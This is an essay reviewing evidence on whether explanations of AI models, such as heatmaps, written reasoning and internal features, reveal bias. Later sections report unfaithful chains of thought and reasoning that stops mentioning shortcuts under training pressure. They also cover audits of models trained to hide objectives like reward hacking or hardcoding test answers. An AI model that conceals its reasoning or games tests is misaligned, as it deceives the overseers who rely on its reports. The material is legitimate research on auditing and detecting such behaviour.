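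This is the most direct test of whether explanations reveal an unsuspected fault, and on the whole its results count against the claim that they do. But all the tasks involved images, and a heatmap shows a blurred background less clearly than a list of weights shows a postcode. The faults were also unrelated to social bias. People might notice a model's reliance on skin colour more quickly than its reliance on stripes, or they might be slower if the model relied on a subtle proxy.

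These experiments also assume an honest provider. Explanations are easy to manipulate, as Adebayo and colleagues note, so a provider can make a biased model's explanations look harmless.

### Evidence that only a machine could see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, agree that people may struggle to use explanations to find unknown faults, but they show that explanations can still contain a lot of information about those faults. They also criticise the measures that Adebayo and colleagues used. They tested one of these, the cause-for-concern measure, on ideal heatmaps constructed to point exactly to the fault and on heatmaps of pure noise. It gave 0.991 for the ideal heatmaps and 0.996 for the noise, so it hardly distinguished between them.

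Their alternative replaces the human examiner with a classifier. They trained 100 faulty and 100 sound models on pictures of simple shapes, where the fault was a small square, a stripe or random noise added to the pictures of one class. They generated explanations from 70 models of each kind and trained the classifier to classify each explanation as coming from a faulty or a sound model. The score is the classifier's accuracy on explanations from the remaining 60 models, and guessing would give 50%.

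| | Square | Stripe | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmaps | 80% | 83% | 72% |
| Influential training images | 89% | 88% | 80% |
| Concepts | 72% | 71% | 74% |

Even when the picture being explained came from the affected class but lacked the added signal, the classifier identified the type of model from a heatmap 84% to 90% of the time. Adebayo and colleagues thought an examiner would fail in this situation.

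Cardozo and colleagues say that people often can't see the differences the classifier used. The classifier also had a large advantage, because it was trained on thousands of explanations labelled with their source. Someone with a single loan model has no collection of faulty and sound copies to learn from, and to build one they would have to know which fault to plant. The result supports the premise that explanations show the fault, but not that people recognise it. That is still encouraging for programs such as SpRAy, which look for unusual patterns across many explanations without needing labelled examples.

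### Clinicians with a biased adviser

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested both premises in a randomised study published in *JAMA* in 2023. They asked 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants to decide whether patients' acute respiratory failure was caused by pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease or a combination of these. Each case included the patient's symptoms, laboratory results and chest X-ray.

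Participants first diagnosed two patients alone, as a baseline. They then saw six more patients, along with an AI model's estimate of how likely each disease was. For three patients the estimates came from an ordinary model, and for the other three from one the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. About half of the participants, chosen at random, also saw heatmaps showing which parts of the X-ray the model had relied on. The biased model's heatmaps highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80.

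| Help from AI | Diagnostic accuracy | Change from baseline (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% | |
| Ordinary model | 75.9% | +2.9 |
| Ordinary model with heatmap | 77.4% | +4.4 |
| Biased model | 61.7% | −11.3 |
| Biased model with heatmap | 63.9% | −9.1 |

The biased model lowered clinicians' accuracy by much more than the ordinary model raised it, and adding heatmaps recovered little of the loss. The improvement of 2.3 points (calculated before rounding) was not statistically significant. Its 95% confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2 points, so the heatmaps might have lowered accuracy slightly more or recovered more than half of the loss. Even at the top of that range, clinicians with a biased model and a heatmap would have done about 4 points worse than clinicians with no AI.

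A heatmap shows which parts of an image influenced a model's output, but not which features of those parts mattered. To discover the bias, a doctor would have had to notice that the highlighted area was bone, connect thin bones with old age, and realise that the model was diagnosing pneumonia from age. Healthcare Dive, a trade news site, reported that nearly 67% of the participants didn't know that AI models could be systematically biased. The researchers suggested that training or written explanations might work better. A sentence such as "the model rated pneumonia as likely mainly because the patient is 84" would make this bias easier to spot.

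The clinicians were also trying to diagnose patients, not examine a model, and each saw only three biased predictions. An examiner who read 300 heatmaps and found bones highlighted in every elderly patient would be much more likely to notice the bias. The study is therefore stronger evidence against relying on users to catch bias as they work than against giving explanations to auditors. But the participants in Adebayo and colleagues' study were asked to assess a model, and most didn't reject the faulty ones.

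### Clinical studies since then

Other studies of clinicians suggest that an AI's prediction usually affects people more than the explanation that comes with it. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023), 86 intensive-care doctors chose doses of fluids and a drug that raises blood pressure for patients with sepsis. Seeing an AI's recommended doses changed what the doctors prescribed, but adding a list of the factors behind the recommendation made no further difference. Doctors who rated the explanations as useful did not follow the explained advice more closely than the others.

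*The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result overall. Ten clinicians estimated the age of a fetus from 65 ultrasound images, first alone, then with an AI's estimate, and finally with an explanation that compared parts of the image with earlier scans. Their average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 with the AI's estimate and to 14.3 with the explanation, but the second drop was not statistically significant.

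Individual results varied widely around the average. Some clinicians did better with explanations and others did worse, and nothing the researchers knew beforehand, such as age or experience, predicted who would benefit. Explanations also made participants more confident in their estimates. Unlike the intensive-care doctors, these clinicians seemed to have some idea of whether the explanations were helping, since those who found them helpful tended to improve, but the evidence for this is weak because there were only ten participants.

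Neither experiment included a biased model, and a review of medical imaging research found few studies that test what happens when the AI is wrong. The review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026), covers 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of AI for medical images. Of the 33 studies that measured understanding, 25 reported an improvement, as did 24 of the 33 that measured trust. Only six explicitly tested whether explanations stop clinicians from accepting wrong answers. Two had positive results, two had negative results, one was mixed and one found no effect. In one of the negative studies, clinicians accepted the AI's answer in 86% of the cases that the researchers had deliberately misclassified.

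The two studies with positive results both tried methods designed to prevent uncritical acceptance. One method presented contrasting explanations, which fits the experiment by Palod and colleagues, where people caught more wrong answers after reading arguments for and against them.

About two-thirds of the studies in the review had ten clinicians or fewer, and Ud Din and colleagues judged 31 of the 51 to be at high risk of unreliable results. In one of the better studies, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans, and AI raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding heatmaps raised it to 88.5%, but the further gain was not statistically significant.

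The rise in trust is itself a concern. More trust is useful if a model is reliable, but explanations that help people detect bias should lower trust in bad models. If explanations make clinicians trust every model a little more, they will also raise trust in biased ones.

### How explanations change lay judgements of fairness

People without specialist training also tend to respond favourably to explanations. *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) reviews research in which explanations made automated decisions seem fairer and narrowed the gap in perceived fairness between automated and human decisions. Whether this effect is desirable depends on whether the decisions are fair. Two experiments in 2026 examined what happens when they may not be.

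In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) built an openly discriminatory model, which predicted that Black men would fail the US bar exam and everyone else would pass. It was right 93.7% of the time because most candidates in every group pass. Predicting a pass for everyone would have been right 94.8% of the time.

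The researchers showed 83 people the profiles of eight candidates and the model's prediction for each. One group saw little else, while the other two also saw details that were accurate but irrelevant to whether the model was fair. People who saw the most detail agreed with the model 83% of the time, compared with 70% for the others, and they trusted it more than people who saw the least.

Participants who were given more information were less likely to notice the discrimination. In the group with the least information, 12 of 28 people mentioned a problem with race or gender, and fewer did so in each of the other groups. Ratings of racial fairness rose from 3.9 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale, but ratings of gender bias, overall bias and ethics did not differ significantly between the groups. Nobody worked out the model's full rule, although three people came close to part of it.

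The extra material didn't identify which inputs had driven a prediction, so Correll and colleagues tested what people take for an explanation more than explanations in the strict sense. A list of input weights with race and sex at the top and zero for everything else would surely have alerted more people. But non-experts may not be able to distinguish a real explanation from material that only looks like one. The people who came closest to finding the discrimination had seen little more than eight profiles and eight predictions, so they were in effect doing a rough outcome test.

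Explanations seem to work better when they show the bias directly. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) asked 48 people without legal training to decide whether prisoners should get parole. The researchers took the prisoners' profiles from the COMPAS data and adjusted them so that people of each race and sex had the same criminal histories. Participants made some decisions alone, some with an AI's recommendation, and some with a recommendation and a chart showing how biased the AI was between ethnic groups.

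With the charts, participants' decisions showed significantly less ethnic and sex bias than those they made alone, but were only marginally fairer than those they made with AI recommendations and no charts. Most of the benefit may therefore have come from the recommendations, which the researchers had balanced to avoid favouring any group.

Daish and colleagues generated the bias figures in the charts at random, half low and half high, rather than taking them from a real model, to see how people would react. The experiment is evidence that people can take a bias into account once they know about it, which is one assumption behind the detection case. It doesn't test whether they could have discovered the bias, because they had already seen it in the chart. To draw such a chart for a real parole model, someone would first have to compare its decisions across ethnic groups.

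## Whether a language model's reasoning or internal workings reveal its bias

Daish and colleagues' charts could show people a model's bias only because they supplied the bias figures. Language models, which generate text one word or piece of a word at a time, seem to offer easier ways to find bias. Many write out their reasoning before they answer, so a recruiter can read, in ordinary English, the reasons a model gives for rejecting a candidate. Researchers can also study the numbers a model computes while it reads a CV and look for signs that those numbers encode the candidate's race or sex.

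### Reasons written before the answer

A chain of thought is the reasoning that a language model writes before its answer. Researchers call it faithful if it includes the factors that actually influenced the answer. Unlike LIME's lists, which are produced after the answer, it comes from the model itself. But the model learned to write it much as it learned to write everything else, and that training doesn't guarantee that the text matches the model's computation.

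*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which Turpin and colleagues added misleading cues to questions, such as a suggested answer from a supposed expert. The cues systematically changed the models' answers, but the written reasoning didn't mention them.

In 2025 Chen and colleagues tested two reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought. They slipped six kinds of hint into multiple-choice questions and measured

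acknowledgement rate = (answers changed by the hint whose reasoning credits the hint) / (answers changed by the hint)

The rate was 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Unfaithful reasoning also tended to be longer than faithful reasoning, so readers can't treat length and detail as signs that reasoning is faithful.

Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, using 498 questions. The models acknowledged the hints at rates from 39.7% to 89.9%, and a model's family and training method predicted its rate better than its size did. Models were least likely to acknowledge hints that appealed to consistency (35.5%) or to a user's stated opinion (53.9%). These figures depend on what counts as acknowledging a hint, since three ways of classifying the same cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

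In a simple keyword count, acknowledgments of the hint appeared in about 87.5% of the models' private reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers. A refused applicant who received only the final answer would miss most of these acknowledgments.

Planted hints are artificial, but *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports unfaithful reasoning on ordinary questions too. Researchers can detect it by asking a model two logically opposed questions and checking whether it switches its argument to support the same answer to both. Reasoning models did better than others on this test but weren't entirely faithful.

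In all of these experiments, researchers discovered the influence by comparing answers. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet didn't mention a hint, its reasoning alone could not have revealed that the hint changed the answer, so a chain of thought that shows no bias should not be taken as proof of a fair decision. Written reasoning can still be useful for detecting bias. If a model writes that it marked a candidate down for being a woman, anyone can understand the problem, and an employer can easily search thousands of chains of thought for such statements. Baker and colleagues argue that chains of thought can be informative enough for this kind of monitoring even if they don't mirror the model's computation exactly.

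### Penalising the wording instead of the behaviour

An employer who found sexism in a model's reasoning might be tempted to train the model not to write it. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes how Google accidentally did something similar. During one training run, a penalty meant to discourage a model from taking shortcuts also applied to what the model wrote in its reasoning.

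Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%, while shortcut-related words in its reasoning fell by 61%. The share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a similar run where the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that a penalty during training caused the drop.

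Anyone who monitored only the wording would have concluded that shortcuts were becoming rarer. Google knew they weren't because it also examined the solutions. The run was small, was not part of any released model, and had nothing to do with race or sex. But a hiring model under pressure to avoid mentioning race might well respond in the same way and keep favoring candidates by race without mentioning it.

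Written reasoning may also come to show less of what a model does. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) quotes a TechCrunch report that OpenAI's Astra model uses a technique called recurrent depth, which lets it work outside the usual sequence of reasoning steps. Someone who reads a model's chain of thought cannot see reasoning that the model never puts into words.

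### Hiring decisions with neutral-sounding reasons

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, looked for unmentioned bias by asking language models to decide whether candidates for IT jobs should get an interview. They used real people's CVs and changed only the names and pronouns to signal whether the candidate was Black or white and a man or a woman. Bertrand and Mullainathan used the same method on employers.

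Every prompt also told the model not to discriminate, in one of four wordings. These instructions worked in a bare version of the task, where four openly available models showed racial gaps of less than 2 percentage points in interview rates. Karvonen and Marks then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, the job's location and a description of company culture from the careers page. With Meta's details, the gap for one model, Mistral Small, rose from 2 points to 11. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no.

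Asking these commercial models to reason first made the gap disappear, but it came back when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The largest gap in any test was 12 points. The gaps always favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men, even after the researchers removed every phrase about diversity from Meta's description.

The researchers searched the written reasoning for references to race or gender, by keyword and with GPT-4o, and found none. Earlier work had suggested that reasoning models can have more faithful chains of thought, so they also tested one, Claude 4 Sonnet. Its decisions on 63 CVs changed depending on the candidate's name and pronouns. None of its reasoning on those CVs cited race or sex as a factor.

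One CV listed an engineering degree and about 20 years of IT work in the military. The model accepted the candidate when the name on the CV was Tamika Williams, on the grounds that the skills would transfer to a private company. It rejected the candidate when the name was Todd Baker, citing an outdated CV format and a lack of experience at modern technology companies. Its reasoning about Williams also mentioned the format, but gave more weight to her strengths.

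Either assessment looks reasonable on its own, like each sentence handed down by Babic and Cohen's imaginary judge, who always cites a lack of remorse. A single reversal could be chance, since a language model may answer the same borderline question differently on another attempt. The consistent preference shows only in an outcome test, here the comparison across many CVs, and the written reasoning would have helped to hide it.

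### An automated search for unmentioned biases

Karvonen and Marks knew which attributes to test. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, tried to remove that requirement. Their program takes a set of job, loan or university applications and works in four steps:

1. A language model reads 30 of the applications and proposes features that might sway a decision, such as a formal writing style.
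2. For each feature, a language model writes two versions of an application, one with the feature and one without it.
3. The model under examination decides on both versions.
4. If the decisions differ, another language model checks whether the reasoning cited the feature as a justification.

Let D⁺ be the number of applications that succeed only with the feature, D⁻ the number that succeed only without it, and n the number tested. The size of the bias is

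effect = (D⁺ − D⁻) / n

The program reports an unmentioned bias if D⁺ and D⁻ differ by more than chance would explain and the reasoning cites the feature in at most 30% of the reversed decisions. It applies a stricter significance threshold when it tests more features, to limit the false alarms that come from running many tests.

The researchers examined seven models. In the loan task, the program found these unmentioned biases:

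| Feature that raised approvals | Models affected | Effect (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Female applicant | 5 | 1.5–2.8 |
| Proficient English | 3 | 2.1–4.8 |
| Formal tone | 2 | 3.3–4.4 |
| Ethnic minority applicant | 2 | 2.0–6.0 |
| Minority religion | 1 | 3.7 |

The sex and race results are in the same direction as those of Karvonen and Marks. The preferences for proficient English and a formal tone were new. In the hiring task, one model also favoured candidates who spoke Spanish, although the job description didn't mention languages.

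Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" for any consistent effect and let others decide which effects are wrong. A bank, for example, might defend a preference for careful, formal applications, but someone who knows that recent immigrants are less likely to write that way might see the style as a proxy for national origin.

Reading the chains of thought can still reveal some bias, as the religion result shows. Adding one sentence about an applicant's faith reversed some of Claude Sonnet 4's decisions. In one example, the model treated the same ratio of debt to income as a decisive problem in one version of the application and an acceptable risk in the other. The reasoning cited religion in 12.4% of the reversed decisions. But an examiner wouldn't know which decisions to read without running the paired test first, and such citations would probably be much rarer in a random sample.

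Models differ widely in how much they disclose. GPT-4.1 cited one race-related feature in its ordinary reasoning 6% of the time, while Grok 4.1 Fast cited it 67.5% of the time. Grok sometimes gave race as a reason to admit a student and sometimes called it irrelevant. The program counts both as mentions, so it could fail to report a model that denies an influence but is still affected by it.

To check the method, the researchers instructed a model to favour or penalise certain features without saying so. The program detected 85% of these hidden biases. But it can find only biases that a language model proposes. It also looks for a difference between D⁺ and D⁻, so it would miss a lender that favours young men and older women equally strongly, because the reversed decisions would cancel out.

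This is an outcome test that partly solves a problem explanations were supposed to solve. The examiner no longer has to name the suspicious attribute in advance, and the program doesn't need access to the model's internals.

### Directions inside a model

When a language model processes a CV, it converts each word or word fragment into a long list of numbers, called activations, and recalculates them in every layer, or stage of processing. Two numbers can give the position of a point on a sheet of paper, and thousands of numbers can give the position of a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. An internal direction is a line through this space along which the activations shift as some property of the text changes, such as whether a name sounds white or Black.

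Karvonen and Marks found such directions by comparing averages. They ran a model on invented scenarios that signalled one group or the other, and averaged the activations for each group to get r₊ and r₋. Then, at each layer, they calculated

u = the difference r₊ − r₋, with each number divided by its usual spread, scaled to length 1

b = ½ (r₊ · u + r₋ · u)

The dot in r₊ · u stands for a projection, which measures how far along the direction a point lies. So b is the position halfway between the two groups. To neutralise the attribute, the researchers moved every activation v to that halfway position while the model was running:

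v′ = v − (v · u − b) u

Suppose an activation has only two numbers, both with a spread of 1. The averages are (5, 6) for CVs with white-sounding names and (2, 2) for those with Black-sounding names. The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so u is (0.6, 0.8). The group averages lie at 7.8 and 2.8 along u, and b is their midpoint, 5.3. A new CV with the activation (6, 4) lies at 6.8. The edit moves it back by 1.5 along u, to (5.1, 2.8), without changing its position at right angles to u. The next layer can then no longer get the candidate's race from this direction, but it still receives whatever else the numbers encode.

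On the four open models, this cut the racial and gender gaps to less than 1 point in most settings and less than 2.5 points in all of them. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points. In the realistic hiring task, the edit also raised one model's overall interview rate from 53.5% to 67.0%. Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to correcting the bias. That probably doesn't explain the whole increase, because raising the rate for one of two equally large groups by 12 points to match the other would raise the average by only 6.

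Researchers can calculate this kind of direction only for an attribute they have already chosen, because it gets its label from the two groups they compare. Adebayo and colleagues' concept method similarly needed someone to think of the hospital tag. In this study, the paired CVs had already exposed the bias, and the direction provided a way to reduce it.

The race direction did help explain why models favoured some candidates, which outcome tests often leave unclear. Karvonen and Marks removed the names from some CVs and added membership of a college alumni group. The models favoured alumni of Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black colleges, over alumni of Georgetown and Emory. Neutralising the race direction, which they had calculated from separate scenarios, greatly reduced the gap. This suggests that the models were inferring race from the college, not just responding to its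 reputation or location.

LIME gave the postcode the same weight whether or not it stood in for ethnicity, so it could not make this distinction. The evidence from the colleges is still indirect, because the race direction might carry other information that differs between the two groups. Even so, it is the best example here of internal analysis helping to detect bias.

### Sparse autoencoders

To find a bias nobody suspects, an examiner would need directions that can be identified without first choosing an attribute. A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network meant to find such directions. It is trained to represent each activation with a few "features" from a large set, and to reconstruct the activation from those features alone.

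*Opening the Black Box of Neural Auction Mechanisms* (2026) gives a compact example from a model that runs auctions. Each activation h has 64 numbers, and the autoencoder has 512 features. It computes

z = Top₃₂(ReLU(Enc(h)))

ĥ = Dec(z)

The encoder, Enc, gives every feature a level of activity. ReLU sets negative levels to zero, and Top₃₂ keeps only the 32 highest. The decoder, Dec, turns what remains into a rebuilt activation, ĥ. Training adjusts both parts to minimise

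average of ‖h − ĥ‖² / 64

Because the autoencoder can use only a few features at a time, each one tends to come to represent a recurring pattern. In the usual design, each feature has its own direction, and the decoder adds up these directions, weighting each by how active its feature is.

The features start out with only numbers. To label one, researchers collect the passages in which it is most active, and a person or another language model describes what the passages have in common. Suppose the bank uses a language model to read loan applications, and feature 212 is most active on the names of six streets. Someone who doesn't know the city might label it "street names" without realizing that all six are in the district where an ethnic minority lives.

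The examiner switches the feature off by setting its activity to zero, rebuilding the activation and letting the model continue from there. If refusals then turn into approvals, the feature contributed to them. The examiner also has to check that rebuilding the activation with every feature left on doesn't change the decisions, since the rebuilt activation never matches the original exactly.

So far there is little evidence that inspecting a model's internals reveals social bias before an outcome test does. Karvonen and Marks tried to predict which models would become biased in realistic hiring tasks by measuring how strongly features related to race and gender affected decisions in simple ones. They saw a suggestive correlation, but they had few models and many ways to run the analysis. They also tried to predict which anti-bias instructions would fail, with inconsistent results. In the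 later layers of models whose written reasoning didn't mention race or gender, they still found features related to both. This hints that the internals may contain information that the chain of thought leaves out.

### Audits with and without access to the inside

A direct way to test whether internal access helps is to hide a fault in a model and ask people to look for it. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue reward hacking and to conceal that objective. Reward hacking means getting high scores from the training process without doing what the designers want. *AuditBench*, by Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), reports that three of the four teams that investigated the model discovered the objective. The teams knew that they were looking for something, which most examiners don't. Four attempts on a single model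 are also too few to rank the tools.

Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced the human teams with an AI agent that could repeat the search many times. They built 56 versions of an open language model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a preference for Russia's interests or constant flattery. They also trained the models not to confess. The agent could chat with the model in every run and had an extra tool in some. At the end of each run, it made up to ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right.

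| Extra tool | Needs access to internals | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 35.5% |
| Continuing many raw texts | No | 58.0% |
| Writing many messages as the user | No | 53.2% |
| Continuing many answers from a supplied opening | No | 51.6% |
| Pushing activations along an "honesty" direction | Yes | 22.3% |

The three best tools needed no access to the tested model's activations. Each used a second language model to write a wide variety of prompts. Sparse autoencoders made little difference overall, and the honesty direction made results worse because it led models to report faults they didn't have.

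The best tool succeeded partly because of how the researchers had planted the behaviours. They trained half of the models on documents describing the behaviour, so a model continuing a raw text might reproduce one of those descriptions. The tool succeeded more than 80% of the time on these models. They trained the other half on example conversations, and when those models also had the stronger training against confession, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points. A hiring model that picked up a racial preference from ordinary text would probably be closer to this second group, since nobody would have written documents describing its preference.

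The hidden behaviour in one set of models was scepticism about AI regulation, which appeared only when they discussed specific laws. On one version, the agent discovered this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone. With a sparse autoencoder it succeeded in 8 of 16, because it could see active features about regulation and criticism of government and then ask about those topics. However, two of the tools that needed no internal access succeeded in 15 runs.

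The other behaviour is closer to discrimination. These models gave only positive feedback to researchers from the AI company Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. None of the tools that used the models' internals helped find this. When the agent had the models write messages as the user, they invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. This led the agent to suspect favouritism, which it confirmed by comparing how the models treated people from different companies. It found the favouritism in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 on another.

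Internal access looks more useful when the examiner has a narrower question. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) tested models that concealed specific information, including one that encoded the user's gender but did not disclose it. In most settings, an AI auditor guessed the concealed information more accurately with tools that read activations than from the conversation alone. Supplying the opening words of an answer also worked very well and required no internal access. But evidence that a model has encoded someone's gender doesn't show that it treats men and women differently.

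Sometimes an explanation contained the evidence and the agent failed to use it. One behaviour that Sheshadri and colleagues studied was cheating on impossible programming tasks by writing code that returned the expected test answers. The sparse autoencoder found features related to the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which were a direct clue to the cheating. The agent usually asked general questions about puzzles and coding instead of checking whether the model was cheating on the tests.

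## Whether the two arguments for explanation are independent

Explanations have a mixed record at finding bias, and outcome tests found several biases that explanations missed. If finding bias were the only reason to make models explainable, better outcome tests might make explanations unnecessary. The autonomy argument is another reason, but only if it doesn't depend on the detection argument.

Independence can mean three different things here:

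1. Either argument can succeed if the other fails.
2. The arguments call for different explanations.
3. They rest on different values.

Two arguments can be independent in one of these ways and not in another. For example, someone might cycle to work to save money and to keep fit. Either reason would be enough on its own, but they use the same bicycle for both.

### Three reasons for wanting explanations

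Selbst and Barocas found that scholars, technologists and policymakers value explanations for three reasons. Some think explanations are good in themselves, because it is degrading to live under decisions one can't understand. Others want explanations to show people how to get a better result next time. Still others want explanations to reveal the basis of a decision, so that people can debate whether it is justified.

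Both arguments value explanations as a means to something else. In the detection case, explanations reveal the basis of decisions so that people can build better models, while in Vaassen's version of the autonomy case, they help people direct their own lives. Selbst and Barocas mention autonomy under the heading of explanations as good in themselves, but Vaassen states that the autonomy argument gives transparency only instrumental value, as a means of supporting autonomy. The argument would still work if neither transparency nor autonomy were valuable in itself, as long as autonomy had some moral weight.

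Colaner (2022) argues in *Is explainable artificial intelligence intrinsically valuable?* that explanations are valuable in themselves, because systems that nobody can explain can be dehumanising. Colaner gives separate arguments from participation, knowledge and actualisation, and presents them as adding to benefits such as fairness and trust.

Suppose auditors have cleared a loan model of bias, and a refused applicant is about to emigrate and will never borrow in the country again. An explanation would not expose any fault, and the applicant could do almost nothing with it. If Colaner is right, the bank still has a reason to give one. Selbst and Barocas accept that explanations have some inherent value, but they point out that this value is hard to weigh against accuracy or fairness and gives little guidance about what kind of explanation to provide. For example, if the bank owes the emigrant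 an explanation purely out of respect, it is unclear whether it should send a list of weights or just a courteous letter.

### Cases where only one argument applies

To test whether either argument can succeed without the other, one can look for situations in which an explanation would help examiners but not affected people, or the reverse. All four combinations are possible:

| | An explanation would help people plan | It would hardly help them plan |
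|---|---|---|
| **It would help examiners find bias** | A bank secretly marks down applicants with prepaid phones, who mostly belong to an ethnic minority | A hospital's model secretly gives emergency patients from one district a lower priority |
| **It would not help examiners find bias** | GOV-1 selects officials fairly, by criteria nobody knows | A bank announces that it refuses everyone born abroad |

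Vaassen stipulates that GOV-1 is fair. In a more realistic example, the bank with the 800 trees lets an auditor examine them in confidence, the auditor discovers the extra risk for marked postcodes, and the bank removes it. That satisfies the detection case for explanation. But an applicant with three missed payments, whom the bank refused both before and after the repair, still doesn't know whether six months of prompt payments would make a difference. Vaassen makes this point about audits that companies might offer to protect trade secrets. Such audits could support accusations of bias but would give applicants nothing to act on.

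The repair did help some people. The applicant on £30,000 has a 12% risk without the marked postcode, so the bank now approves the loan. But the applicant knows no more than before about how the bank decides. Correcting a bias can therefore give people more options without helping them understand the decisions made about them.

The argument from detection can also hold without the other, as in the hospital example. Patients don't plan their lives around their place in an emergency queue, and someone who arrives unconscious can't use advice about it. But if the model gives patients from one district lower priority for no medical reason, an explanation that reveals this could save lives.

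If a bank announces that it refuses everyone born abroad, nobody needs an explanation to find the bias. The announcement spares those people a futile application, but they can't change where they were born. More explanation would achieve very little, and the rule would still be wrong. If the bank had kept the rule secret, revealing it would have mattered a great deal to a regulator but much less to the applicants' plans.

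So either argument can succeed if the other fails. But many important decisions resemble the one about prepaid phones. People plan for loans, jobs and university places, and the models used for these decisions can also be biased, so both arguments will often apply to the same model.

### Who needs an explanation, and what it should contain

Even when both arguments apply, they can call for different explanations.

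| | Detection case | Autonomy case |
|---|---|---|
| Who needs the explanation | Someone who can correct or challenge the model | Everyone whose plans depend on the decision |
| When | When there is reason to suspect a fault | Before people make choices that affect the decision |
| What it should cover | Any factor that may be unacceptable, even if its effect is small or nobody can change it | The main factors that people can change |
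| What could replace it | Outcome tests | Other ways to get the same good, or decisions that a person can explain |

One competent examiner may be enough to find a bias that affects 10,000 people, and all of them benefit from the correction even if they never learn of it. But an explanation helps people plan only if it reaches them, so one kept in a regulator's files doesn't help a student choose a degree.

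The arguments also differ in whether they depend on suspicion of the model. Doshi-Velez and colleagues observe that newly qualified doctors have to explain their decisions to senior colleagues but experienced doctors don't, because experienced doctors make fewer mistakes and their time is worth more. By the same reasoning, a model with a long, clean record would need less explaining. But GOV-1's clean record doesn't help a student who wants a government job learn what the model rewards.

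Students also need the information early. Vaassen points out that a causal explanation can be hypothetical and come before the decision. An adviser might tell a candidate that she would not get the job if she applied this year, because she hasn't finished her studies. An examiner looking for bias can usually wait until real decisions have been made, although people suffer from the bias in the meantime.

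The two arguments can even lead to opposite conclusions about which facts are worth reporting. In Vaassen's example of the Twitter handle without numerals, the effect is too small and rare to matter for planning, but an examiner would want to know why the effect depends on race and sex, and might suspect that the model contains similar patterns.

Selbst and Barocas discuss a lender that adds up points for eight factors, and an applicant who misses the pass mark by one point. No short list of main reasons would be accurate. Explaining the whole scoring rule would give the applicant everything they need, because one more point on any factor would be enough to pass.

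The same account could easily leave a bias hidden. Suppose one of the eight factors is years at the current address, and majority applicants get seven points for it on average while minority applicants get three. The applicant can read the rule without learning of this difference. Selbst and Barocas accept that a published rule exposes anything openly objectionable, but they think predicting a rule's effects on different groups from the rule alone is little more than guesswork. An examiner also needs to know how the inputs vary between groups.

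Respect for autonomy can count against requiring explanations. Doshi-Velez and colleagues note that society doesn't usually demand reasons for highly personal decisions. Before 1969, married people in the US had to prove wrongdoing such as adultery to get a divorce, but every state now allows divorce without a specific reason. A bank has no private life to protect, so it can't use this argument to justify secrecy. Someone who uses an app to choose a lodger for their own home might be able to, though there could still be reason to check the app for racial bias.

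### Substitutes that serve only one purpose

An outcome test can partly replace explanations as a way to find bias, but it is almost no use to applicants for planning. An applicant who knows that the bank approves minority applicants at 90% of the majority rate still doesn't know whether to pay off a debt or look for a better job first.

Other substitutes help with planning but not with detection. In *Accuracy is not all you need!*, Buijsman (2026) argues that an opaque model can be acceptable if people can explain the final decision without referring to the model. In one example, an AI system screens health insurance claims and automatically pays those with high scores. Employees assess the rest without any help from the AI. An employee who rejects a claim can therefore explain why to the claimant, and the insurer can publish clear standards for rejection.

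Buijsman thinks this arrangement preserves people's autonomy, which seems right, but it could still hide discrimination. Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups make claims. The AI automatically pays 800 claims from the majority and 500 from the minority, and employees review the rest. In each group, a fifth of the claims don't meet the insurer's standards, and these are spread evenly between the claims the AI pays and the claims employees review. The employees apply the standards correctly, so they reject 40 claims from the majority and 100 from the minority.

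| | Majority | Minority |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Paid automatically | 800 | 500 |
| Read by an employee | 200 | 500 |
| Rejected | 40 | 100 |

All 140 people whose claims were rejected can get a true explanation, and each rejection is correct by the insurer's standards. Yet minority claimants are two and a half times as likely to be rejected, because the AI approves more of the majority's invalid claims. Comparing the rejection rates would reveal the disparity, but reading the 140 explanations would not.

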